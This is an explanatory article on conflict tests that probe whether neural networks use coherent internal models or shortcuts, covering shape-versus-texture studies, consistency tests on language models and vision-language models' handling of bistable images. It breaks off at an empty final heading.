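# Conflict tests for neural networks: coherent internal models or shortcuts

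## How a conflict test works

A neural network is a computer program produced by training rather than written line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network can be very accurate even when it is unclear how it gets its answers. It may have formed a consistent internal picture of its subject, or it may rely on cues that usually accompanied the right answer in the training data. A conflict test is an experiment for deciding between these two explanations. The experimenter finds an input for which they predict different behaviour, or one that allows two incompatible readings, and records what the network answers and, where possible, what it represents internally.

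### Why accuracy cannot settle it

Engineers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection as its training examples, so any regularity in the training examples, accidental or not, also appears in the test examples. To show why this is a problem, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could solve this in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the positions were changed it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to use position.

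In this literature, a shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Real systems learn shortcuts too. One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital (from a metal token on the scan, for instance), and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. Calling a rule a shortcut also involves human judgement. People call position a shortcut in the star and moon pictures because they had shape in mind, though nothing in the pictures marks shape as the proper rule.

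Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result just as well. They adapt this from Morgan's Canon, an old maxim of animal psychology. It is a sensible default, but to find out whether a network is in fact using a shortcut, researchers have to test it on inputs where the shortcut and the ability would lead to different answers.

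In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to report the current value of a fact. Each artificial training document states one value several times and later replaces it with a new value, stated once, so the rules "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" give the same answer on every document. All 75 networks, from three training runs in each of 25 settings, scored at least 99.9%.

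Then they edited the documents so that the old value appeared once and the new one many times. The right answer and the length stayed the same, and only the rarity rule now pointed to the old value. For each network, they counted how often the edit shifted the odds towards the old value. In one setting, the three runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, yet they gave 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7%. The scores did not show this variation, and anyone who had trained just one of the networks might have drawn a confident conclusion that the next run would contradict.

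### Three ways to create a conflict

The most familiar design puts two conflicting cues into one input. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses pictures that each have an object label and a texture label, which agree at a chosen rate during training. One test set keeps the usual match between the labels, and another makes them conflict. Two further sets each weaken one cue and leave the other intact, which shows whether the network can use each cue alone. For the conflict pictures, the experimenter reports the share of answers that follow the object and the share that follow the texture. Both are needed because a network can also give an answer that fits neither.

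The same design works outside image recognition. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into actions. In training, an instruction tends to appear with a particular irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction with a cue that usually accompanied a different one. The "shortcut rate" is the percentage of all these trials in which the system attempts the task the cue suggests instead of the one in the instruction.

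A network's apparent preference for one cue may mean very little if the other cue is harder to make out. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) raises this objection to the standard image set for such tests, in which even people often struggle to recognise both cues.

Ambiguous inputs are different because neither answer is wrong. A sentence or picture fits two readings, and the experimenter wants to know which one the network uses and whether it sticks to it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that a question may have several valid answers even though a given model only ever produces one of them. That model has no second reading to choose, so its consistency doesn't show how it handles a choice. To guard against this, the experimenter can add a word or two that forces each reading in turn and check that the network can follow both.

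In the remaining design, the experimenter trains a network on data that fit two rules equally well, then tests it on cases where the rules give different answers. The stars and moons example and Liao and Liang's document example both use this design. Its advantage is that the experimenter made the training data and so knows that both rules fit. The drawback is having to train networks from scratch, which usually means small ones.

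### What the network might do

The simplest result is that the network follows the same cue or reading every time. This shows a firm preference, but does not by itself show whether the preferred rule is part of a coherent internal model.

A network may instead give some weight to both readings. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a version of this inside language models. The experimenters gave the models four worked examples, three that followed one rule (such as addition) and one that followed another. Internal signals for both rules appeared at the same time, with no sign of an early choice between them.

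The network's choice may also vary between items or training seeds, so averages can mislead. A figure of 50% can come from a network that has no clear preference on any input, from one that has a clear preference on each input but not the same one across inputs, or from pooling two training runs that consistently favor opposite choices.

The last kind of result is a blend of the two answers. Suppose one reading makes the answer 10, the other makes it 20, and the network outputs 15. That output is correct under neither reading, so it may reflect confusion. But it is also the best single number to give if training penalised the square of the error and the two readings are equally likely. Whether a blend counts against a network therefore depends on what its training rewarded.

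A conflict test assumes that the conflict affects the network's internal state. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes "objective" conflict, which is present in the input, from "effective" conflict, which shows up in the model's internal state. Objective conflict can occur without effective conflict, and in that case the model isn't choosing between the conflicting sides, even if its output looks like a choice.

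### Two questions about one input

Coherence depends mostly on whether a network's answers fit together, which counting them one at a time doesn't show. For example, the sentence "The bat lay on the garage floor" has two readings, and each determines the answers to two questions: does the bat have wings, and did someone manufacture it? The answers are yes and no if the bat is an animal, but no and yes if it is a piece of sports equipment.

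Suppose two networks answer both questions about a long list of such sentences. The first picks a reading at random for each sentence, with even odds, and answers both questions from it, so its answers always match. The second uses a separate heuristic for each question, and each heuristic independently favours either reading with even odds. Half of its pairs of answers match, and the other half describe a winged thing made in a factory or a wingless thing that nobody made. On each question taken alone, both networks favour the animal 50% of the time, so no statistic about single answers can distinguish them. They can be distinguished only by joint consistency, which is whether answers to different questions fit the same reading.

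The test is strongest when both readings are equally likely. If two independent heuristics each favour a given reading with probability *p*, their answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but 0.82 when *p* is 0.9, so a model that uses separate heuristics can look fairly coherent when one reading is much more likely. Asking more questions also strengthens the test, since with five questions at even odds, independent heuristics all agree on one reading only one time in 16.

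A third possibility is that the network may give each reading a probability of one half because the sentence is ambiguous. This is coherent if the network also gives the right probabilities to pairs of answers. "Wings, not manufactured" should get one half, "no wings, manufactured" should get the other half, and the combinations that fit neither reading should get zero.

Transformers can represent this kind of uncertainty. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes networks trained on the output of a random process with three hidden states. Their internal activity encoded, in an easily readable form, the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains that such a distribution changes by Bayes' rule with each new observation and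 determines the probabilities of all possible continuations. It therefore covers combinations of answers as well as single answers, so holding two readings at once is not a defect.

Random sampling complicates the experiment. A standard language model computes the same internal state from the same sentence on every run, but the software then picks the next word at random according to the model's output probabilities. A model that holds both readings may therefore give opposite answers on different runs. It also matters a good deal whether the experimenter asks both questions in one conversation or puts each to a fresh copy of the model.

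| How the network works | Answers for each reading | Matching pairs, one conversation | Matching pairs, fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles each sentence on one reading | half and half | all | all |
| Weights both readings equally and links the answers | half and half | all | half |
| Uses a separate even-odds heuristic per question | half and half | half | half |

Neither way of asking is enough by itself. In a single conversation, the network may have settled on a reading only after the first question, and questioning fresh copies doesn't distinguish uncertainty from unconnected heuristics.

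The game of 20 questions illustrates the first of these limits. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It can just make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, regenerating the reply may produce a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

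Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which target it had selected, so the question never appeared in the main game. In a number-guessing version, OpenAI's GPT-4o named a new target on about 43% of turns, which showed that it had not committed to one, even though a second model that checked its answers found no contradictions in them.

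Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. In each trial, they told a fresh copy of a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was 1, or in other trials whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has fixed on a number and answers truthfully, the frequencies of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to one. For eleven of the models, the sum was close to zero because they nearly always said no.

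That result is worse than a failure to commit to one number, because a model that kept all ten open and said "yes" as often as its probabilities warranted would still reach a sum of one. A sum near one should also be interpreted cautiously, since it can be luck. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 for ten numbers, but 2.18 for three and 0.08 for twenty.

The same researchers also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the model never having settled on an object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the model still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, so much of the inconsistency must be ordinary error. Any test of joint consistency needs a control like this, in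 which the experimenter states the reading outright and counts the contradictions that remain.

### Looking inside the network

Behavioural evidence is limited, and most experiments on this subject also examine the network's internals. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes on a new list. In a transformer, every word or word fragment has its own list at each layer, and an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text.

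*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces how Llama3-8B, an open-weights language model, answers prompts like "226 − 68 =". A few attention components carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the later layers compute the answer.

The researchers used linear probes to locate the answer in the network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier, little more than a weighted sum, trained to read a property from the activations. The probes identified the right answer with high accuracy only at the final position, from layer 16 on.

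Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a more powerful probe might compute the property itself from a mere record of the input, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network. Even a linear probe shows only that information is present. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls a representation "inert" if a probe can decode it but it plays no part in the response.

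To show that a network uses a piece of information, one has to intervene on its activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or setting some of them by hand, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. An early example comes from a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text.

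Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with an average, to see what depends on that component. Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything outside the arithmetic components they had identified, and the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure.

In a conflict test, these tools, unlike questions, let a researcher steer the network from the animal reading of the bat to the other one. Both answers should flip if they depend on a single representation of the bat, but one may flip without the other if each has its own heuristic.

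When researchers do not know what to look for, they can search with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can name.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, are wary of relying on such features. The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data, and steering with them works on some inputs but not others. They also show that a network's internal units can be as ambiguous as its behaviour. If all doctors in a network's training data are men and all men are doctors, a unit that becomes active for every doctor may stand for "doctor" or for "male", and inspecting it on that data cannot show which. Interpretability therefore needs conflict inputs as much as behavioural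 testing does, in this case a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who is not a man.

### World models and bags of heuristics

People use the phrase "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to define it precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the actual living room, the input is a camera image, and the world model is the robot's situation on a simplified floor plan.

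In symbols, let *w* be a state of the world and *α*(*w*) the input that it produces. Let *f*₁ be the part of the network that turns this input into activations, and *f*₂ the part that turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions *g* and *φ* such that

*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*).

The right-hand side simplifies the room directly into a position on the floor plan. The left-hand side reads a position off the network's activations, and the two positions must match. In practice, *g* is often a linear probe.

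This definition is easy to satisfy in trivial ways, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would force the network to have it. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the network's output, which steering can test. Correct answers are not part of the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a giant lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

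They also concede that the equation will hold only approximately in real networks. Whatever the equation leaves unexplained may be heuristics, and they think many networks combine a world model with a collection of heuristics. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A conflict test that forces a choice between "world model" and "shortcuts" may therefore misdescribe a network that has both.

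Others think that the models rely mostly on heuristics. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes today's generative systems as having learned "scores of disconnected rules of thumb", some of which may contradict each other. The arithmetic study offers the most concrete example. One unit in Llama3-8B raises the score of every number from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, and for 226 − 68 their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to some such pattern. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Mitchell expects such systems to be brittle in sufficiently new situations, though she suspects that people also mix abstract models with rules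 of thumb.

Even a single network can be hard to classify as using a coherent internal model or shortcuts. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions and found that it organises the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, the groups to which the rules of Sudoku apply. That is a world model by most standards. But the network also places certain digits using dedicated units, each of which detects that only one digit is still possible in one particular cell. Taken individually, these units look much like shortcuts.

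Failing a conflict test is no easier to interpret than passing one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside a network whose routes through Manhattan had suggested that its map was incoherent. A network that gives inconsistent answers may lack a coherent internal model, or it may have one but fail to track its current position in it.

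## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

The best-known conflict test concerns object recognition. Until the late 2010s, many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks, then the standard type for images, recognised objects by their shape. These networks slide small filters across a picture. Their early layers respond to edges, and researchers commonly thought that later layers combined edges into parts such as wheels and ears, and parts into objects such as cars and cats. Some findings did not fit this account, because the networks did well on pictures whose parts were scrambled, which destroys shape, and badly on sketches, which keep shape but lose surface texture.

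Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two explanations against each other with pictures in which shape and texture belong to different objects. ("CNN" is short for convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.)

### A cat with elephant skin

The pictures come from style transfer, a technique that itself uses a trained network. A program takes one image for content, such as a cat, and another for style, such as a close-up of elephant skin. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's activations, which record what is where, are close to those for the cat, and the correlations between its features, which ignore position, are close to those for the skin. The result has the outline of a cat and the grey wrinkles of an elephant.

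The experiment used 16 categories, from airplane to truck, with ten photographs and three textures for each. Bottles and other manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only photographs and textures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly, so each cue was enough for a correct classification before the two were combined. They made 1,280 combined pictures and excluded from the results the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

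Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then saw a burst of visual noise and clicked on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, which these networks lack. The researchers told the participants there was no right or wrong answer.

If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

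The human participants had a shape bias of 95.9%, meaning that they would usually call a cat with elephant skin a cat. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, chose the texture more often than the shape. Their shape biases were 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The human result may not hold for other primates. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, showed the same pictures to two trained macaques. The animals did well when shape and texture agreed, but their answers to the conflicting pictures varied greatly depending on which shape and texture were paired. They recognised elephant shapes with chair textures only 14% of the time.

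Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or from their training data. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. A network of this design can therefore learn to rely on shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage it.

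A network that could only examine patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its first five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even when trained on repainted pictures. Texture is therefore a shortcut in the sense introduced earlier, because small patches are nearly enough to label ordinary photographs but not repainted ones. By the same measure, a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.4% on the repainted pictures, while the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The second network also handled most kinds of visual noise it had not seen in training better than the standard one did, but not blur.

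### What the score leaves out

The formula counts only answers that match one of the two cues. Suppose that three imaginary networks each classify 1,000 conflict pictures:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 560 | 200 | 30% |
| B | 24 | 56 | 920 | 30% |
| C | 240 | 60 | 700 | 80% |

A and B get the same score, though B recognises almost nothing. C gives exactly as many shape answers as A, and looks far more shape-based only because it is worse at recognising textures.

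The hard-to-recognise pictures mentioned earlier make this a practical problem. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports average results for a large group of convolutional networks. With all of ImageNet's labels available, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so three-quarters matched neither. With a restricted list of labels, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. For the same networks and pictures, putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

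People mainly had trouble recognising the textures. Participants' agreement about what they saw was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same researchers built a replacement set in which shape and texture appear in separate pictures and are both easy to recognise. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original pictures and 0.49, or about even, on the new ones. However, each new picture contains only one cue, so the new test compares how well the network recognises each cue alone and no longer shows which it favours when the two conflict.

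### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing a choice between shape and texture. A network may follow texture when the two conflict because texture is more conspicuous in those images, without depending on it in ordinary photographs. They also point out that the texture in the original pictures covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than of the shape, and that it includes colours and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

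Their alternative was to weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy fell. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. Using a 6×6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. This time the participants chose from written names and could also answer "not clear".

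The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The vision transformer divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them by attention. The version of CLIP used here is also a vision transformer, trained to match pictures with captions.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
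| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Smoothing the texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy about as much as the coarse shuffle did, and the fine shuffle lowered it far more. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduces this dependence in ResNet-50, but some other convolutional networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet, still kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the fine shuffle.

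The comparison between columns is less reliable than the comparison between rows because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so part of the larger drop may come from the stronger treatment. Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the pieces meet, so the researchers tested the effect of drawing similar lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, which means the lines lower the score but do not account for the whole effect.

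They then repeated the treatments on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Networks for everyday photographs again lost the most performance from shuffling. The medical networks depended more on colour, except those for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Colour often matters for diagnosis in skin and tissue images. Satellite networks lost the most from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues suggest this is because texture-like patterns define fields and residential areas. If so, a network that recognises farmland by its texture is using a defining property of farmland, so it would be odd to call that a shortcut.

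### Striped squares and dotted circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the original conclusion but criticises both experiments. Like Burgert and colleagues, Kayyam objects that the 2018 pictures have texture in the background. Kayyam also objects that suppression never fully removes either cue, so a network that does well on smoothed pictures may be using the texture that remains.

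Kayyam's own pictures are much simpler, 28 pixels wide and showing either a striped square or a dotted circle at varying sizes and positions. The texture stays inside the object, and either cue is enough to solve the training task. After training, Kayyam tested the networks on pictures with the textures swapped or with one cue removed. All the networks were close to perfect when shape and texture agreed, but accuracy fell sharply when the textures were swapped, because the answers followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both kinds of test pointed to a reliance on texture.

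This is good evidence that a network can ignore a shape that predicts the answer perfectly. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Kayyam attributes the preference for texture to the architecture, in which small filters favour local detail and later steps discard exact positions. But Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias from 22% to 81% by changing only the training data. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but not the mechanism, and that the old preference returns when conditions change. However, Kayyam also found the advantage of texture in a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no local filters, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Another problem is that the texture-only pictures are textured from edge to edge, so they contain more texture than the training objects did.

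The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The abstract of Kayyam's *Position* attributes most earlier evidence of shape bias to local fragments of outline rather than the arrangement of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues also find that local fragments matter most. Their basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, which would be surprising if it depended on the overall outline. Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call the fragments. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, but acknowledge that it contains shapes at a small enough scale, such as the individual bottles in a bottle texture.

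### Preference and reliance

Conflict tests also measure which cue a network prefers, while suppression tests measure how much its accuracy depends on each cue. Suppose a network can identify any object from texture or shape alone, but uses shape only when texture is missing. When the cues conflict, it always follows texture, so its shape bias is zero. Yet removing either cue doesn't reduce its accuracy, because it can use the other. A conflict test would therefore show an absolute preference for texture, and a suppression test would show no reliance on it.

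Preference measures which cue decides the answer when both are present. A network that prefers one cue may still represent the other. Reliance measures how much the network needs a cue, and it can be low even for a cue the network uses constantly if something else can replace it. Preference is needed to predict how a network will behave on strange pictures, while reliance is needed to predict how it will handle the loss of a cue, such as colour in a badly lit room.

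Neither figure is strong evidence about whether the network represents a coherent object. A coherent representation of a cat would relate the ears, legs and tail to one another, but a network could have a high shape bias just by detecting ears. A better test would change only the arrangement of the parts.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produces the patches by adjusting them towards both pictures at each step. Because the two pictures share the same patches, a network cannot tell them apart using an unordered collection of local details. A network gets credit only if it identifies both pictures, and with nine categories, guessing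 succeeds on about one pair in 81.

The score varied widely across 86 networks, even between networks with similar ordinary accuracy. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 24% of the pairs right, while one of the same size trained on images with captions got 78%. The best networks were transformers trained either with captions or without any labels, such as DINOv2, and they came close to human performance. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, barely changed this score. Much of the improvement in shape bias may therefore have come from suppressing texture, with little gain in the ability to process an object as a whole.

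Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the near neighbours and left the distant patches. So this network uses long-range relations between parts, which neither shape bias nor suppression can show. This still doesn't show that it has a full model of the object, because the test only requires the network to name the object.

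### Whether a prompt can change the preference

Vision-language models connect an image network, the vision encoder, to a language model, so a user can ask for the shape or the texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many of these models on the original conflict pictures. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above the old convolutional networks but well below people. Rewording the request changed the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49% to as much as 72%, with little effect on accuracy.

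Instructions don't fully control which cue people use either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and report the texture, their shape bias fell only to about 70%. A system's failure to follow such an instruction is therefore poor evidence that it can't use the cue it was told to report.

The 2024 study also looked for the point where one cue prevails and the other drops out. The encoders' output appeared to contain both cues, since the complete models often chose differently from their encoders alone. But the language model then assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of pictures. The second most likely answer was usually a third object that was not in the picture, which is not what one would expect if the model were weighing the shape against the texture.

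Newer models are similarly one-sided with other cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests seven further conflicts, such as left against right, foreground against background, and a pictured object against a word written over it. Another conflict combined the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of a second. People followed the coarse content 79.5% of the time, and no model exceeded 61%. Some preferences depended heavily on model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model chose the object over the written word in 29.4% of cases and the 27-billion-parameter model in 96.5%.

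Optimised prompts gave almost complete control over some conflicts. In the four models tested, prompts asking for the written word produced it at least 98% of the time, and prompts asking for the object were nearly as effective. Prompts aimed at the coarse or the fine content succeeded only 48% to 68% of the time, and prompts aimed at one colour channel had very little effect.

Linear probes suggest that prompts steer some cues better than others because a prompt can only select among cues that reach the language model in a usable form. The probes recovered position, object and word cues from the models' activations with 96% to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 72% for coarse and fine content and 49% for colour channels. Instead of prompting, the researchers then trained a few extra vectors to feed into the encoder alongside the picture, leaving the model itself unchanged. This let them steer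 the coarse and fine conflict to between 87% and 99%, but most colour preferences were still hard to steer.

Showing the models five example pictures in which the answer always followed the chosen cue worked much less well than telling them which cue to use. A model that could state the rule often did not follow it. When the cue was the written word, the models described the rule correctly in 74% to 100% of their explanations but followed it in only 3% to 35% of their answers.

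## The duck-rabbit and other images with two readings

A cat with elephant skin gives conflicting evidence, but people have little trouble deciding that it is a cat. The duck-rabbit, a drawing known from an 1892 German magazine, has no single correct answer. It shows an animal's head with two long shapes that can be either a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears, and each reading accounts for the whole drawing. Psychologists call such images bistable. Other well-known examples are the Necker cube, Rubin's vase, and a drawing of a woman who looks either young or old. The Necker cube is a wireframe cube that seems to be viewed either from above or from below, and the outline of Rubin's vase also forms two faces in profile.

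*The Aesthetic Appreciation of Multi-Stable Images* notes that people see the two readings in turn but never together. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* reports that each reading of the Necker cube lasts a few seconds before the other replaces it, although the picture stays the same. Viewers can partly control these reversals but cannot prevent them entirely, as *What happens in the brain of meditators when perception changes* explains. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) lists several proposed causes. The neurons behind the current reading may tire, random noise in the brain may trigger the switch, or the viewer's attention may shift.

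All of these causes act over time, whereas most vision-language models encode a still picture only once and write every answer from the same activations. Asking the model to look again, or sampling another answer, may change the answer to the other animal. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) regard this as a new report from the same encoding, not a reversal like those people experience, and suggest that a closer comparison would need a model that crops or zooms in on the picture as it reasons. A model's statement that it will check the figure again doesn't show that it does, because the statement may just be a learned phrase. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues test for this by swapping the picture for a similar one partway through and checking whether the model detects the change.

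Tests on still images therefore measure whether a single report names only one reading (exclusivity) and how easily changing the picture or the question changes that report.

Image classifiers without a language model can also report only one of two images. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, averaged pairs of photographs pixel by pixel and showed people the blends for a tenth of a second. The participants named only one of the two images in 70.5% of trials and both in 6%. VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, identified only one in 76.5% and both in 17.4%. Unlike the duck-rabbit, each blend contains two pictures, so naming both would be correct. One picture seems to have overpowered the other, rather than the blend being ambiguous. The sharpness of brightness changes in each photograph alone predicted the network's choice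 77% of the time and people's choice 74% of the time. A network can therefore report only one image through simple competition between features, without a coherent interpretation of the scene.

### Twelve models and 29 pictures

Panagopoulou and colleagues ran the first broad test of vision-language models on bistable images. They collected 29 pictures and altered each in 121 ways, changing its brightness, tint, resolution or rotation. For each picture, they compared the probabilities each model gave to two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit". Most of the twelve models had a clear preference, usually for the duck, for the faces in Rubin's vase and for the cube seen from above. The averages were closer to even (61% for the duck and 64% for the faces), partly because some models preferred opposite readings.

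Most changes to the picture other than rotation had little effect. The language model seemed to matter more. One version of BLIP-2 tended to prefer the opposite reading to CLIP's, even though it uses CLIP to encode pictures. Versions of BLIP-2 with the same image training but different language models also had nearly opposite preferences for some pictures.

Even the wording of the labels could reverse the result. One picture can be seen as either a grimacing face or a beggar. When Panagopoulou and colleagues replaced the labels with synonyms, including the rarer word "panhandler" for "beggar", the average probability of the face rose from 26% to 94%.

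At full strength, some of the changes left only a blank field of one colour, and most models still had similar preferences. With nothing in the image to distinguish the labels, these models were choosing between phrases, so the test partly measured the language model's habits. Forcing a choice between two labels has the same weakness here as in the shape and texture tests.

The models' preferences also matched people's poorly. For most pictures, this comparison used only three people, all students at one American institution. An earlier experiment with 70 participants gave better data on eight variants of Rubin's vase. People favoured the vase in two of those variants, but the models did not.

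### Memorised illusions

The duck-rabbit is a poor test picture because it is famous. Models learn from web pages that show and explain it, so a model that mentions both animals may be repeating the explanation.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested eight models on pictures that resemble ten famous illusions but are not illusions themselves. An ordinary duck replaced the duck-rabbit. Most of the other pictures imitated what *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* calls stable illusions, in which the viewer steadily sees something false. For example, one classic illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, but in Ullman's version the lines were unequal.

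GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini handled the real illusions best, but they also reported most of the imitations as illusions, even when the question didn't call them illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of the imitations, partly because they were following the question's false statement. Ullman thinks the models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from their training data, which would also explain their success on the real illusions.

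### Drawings that no model has memorised

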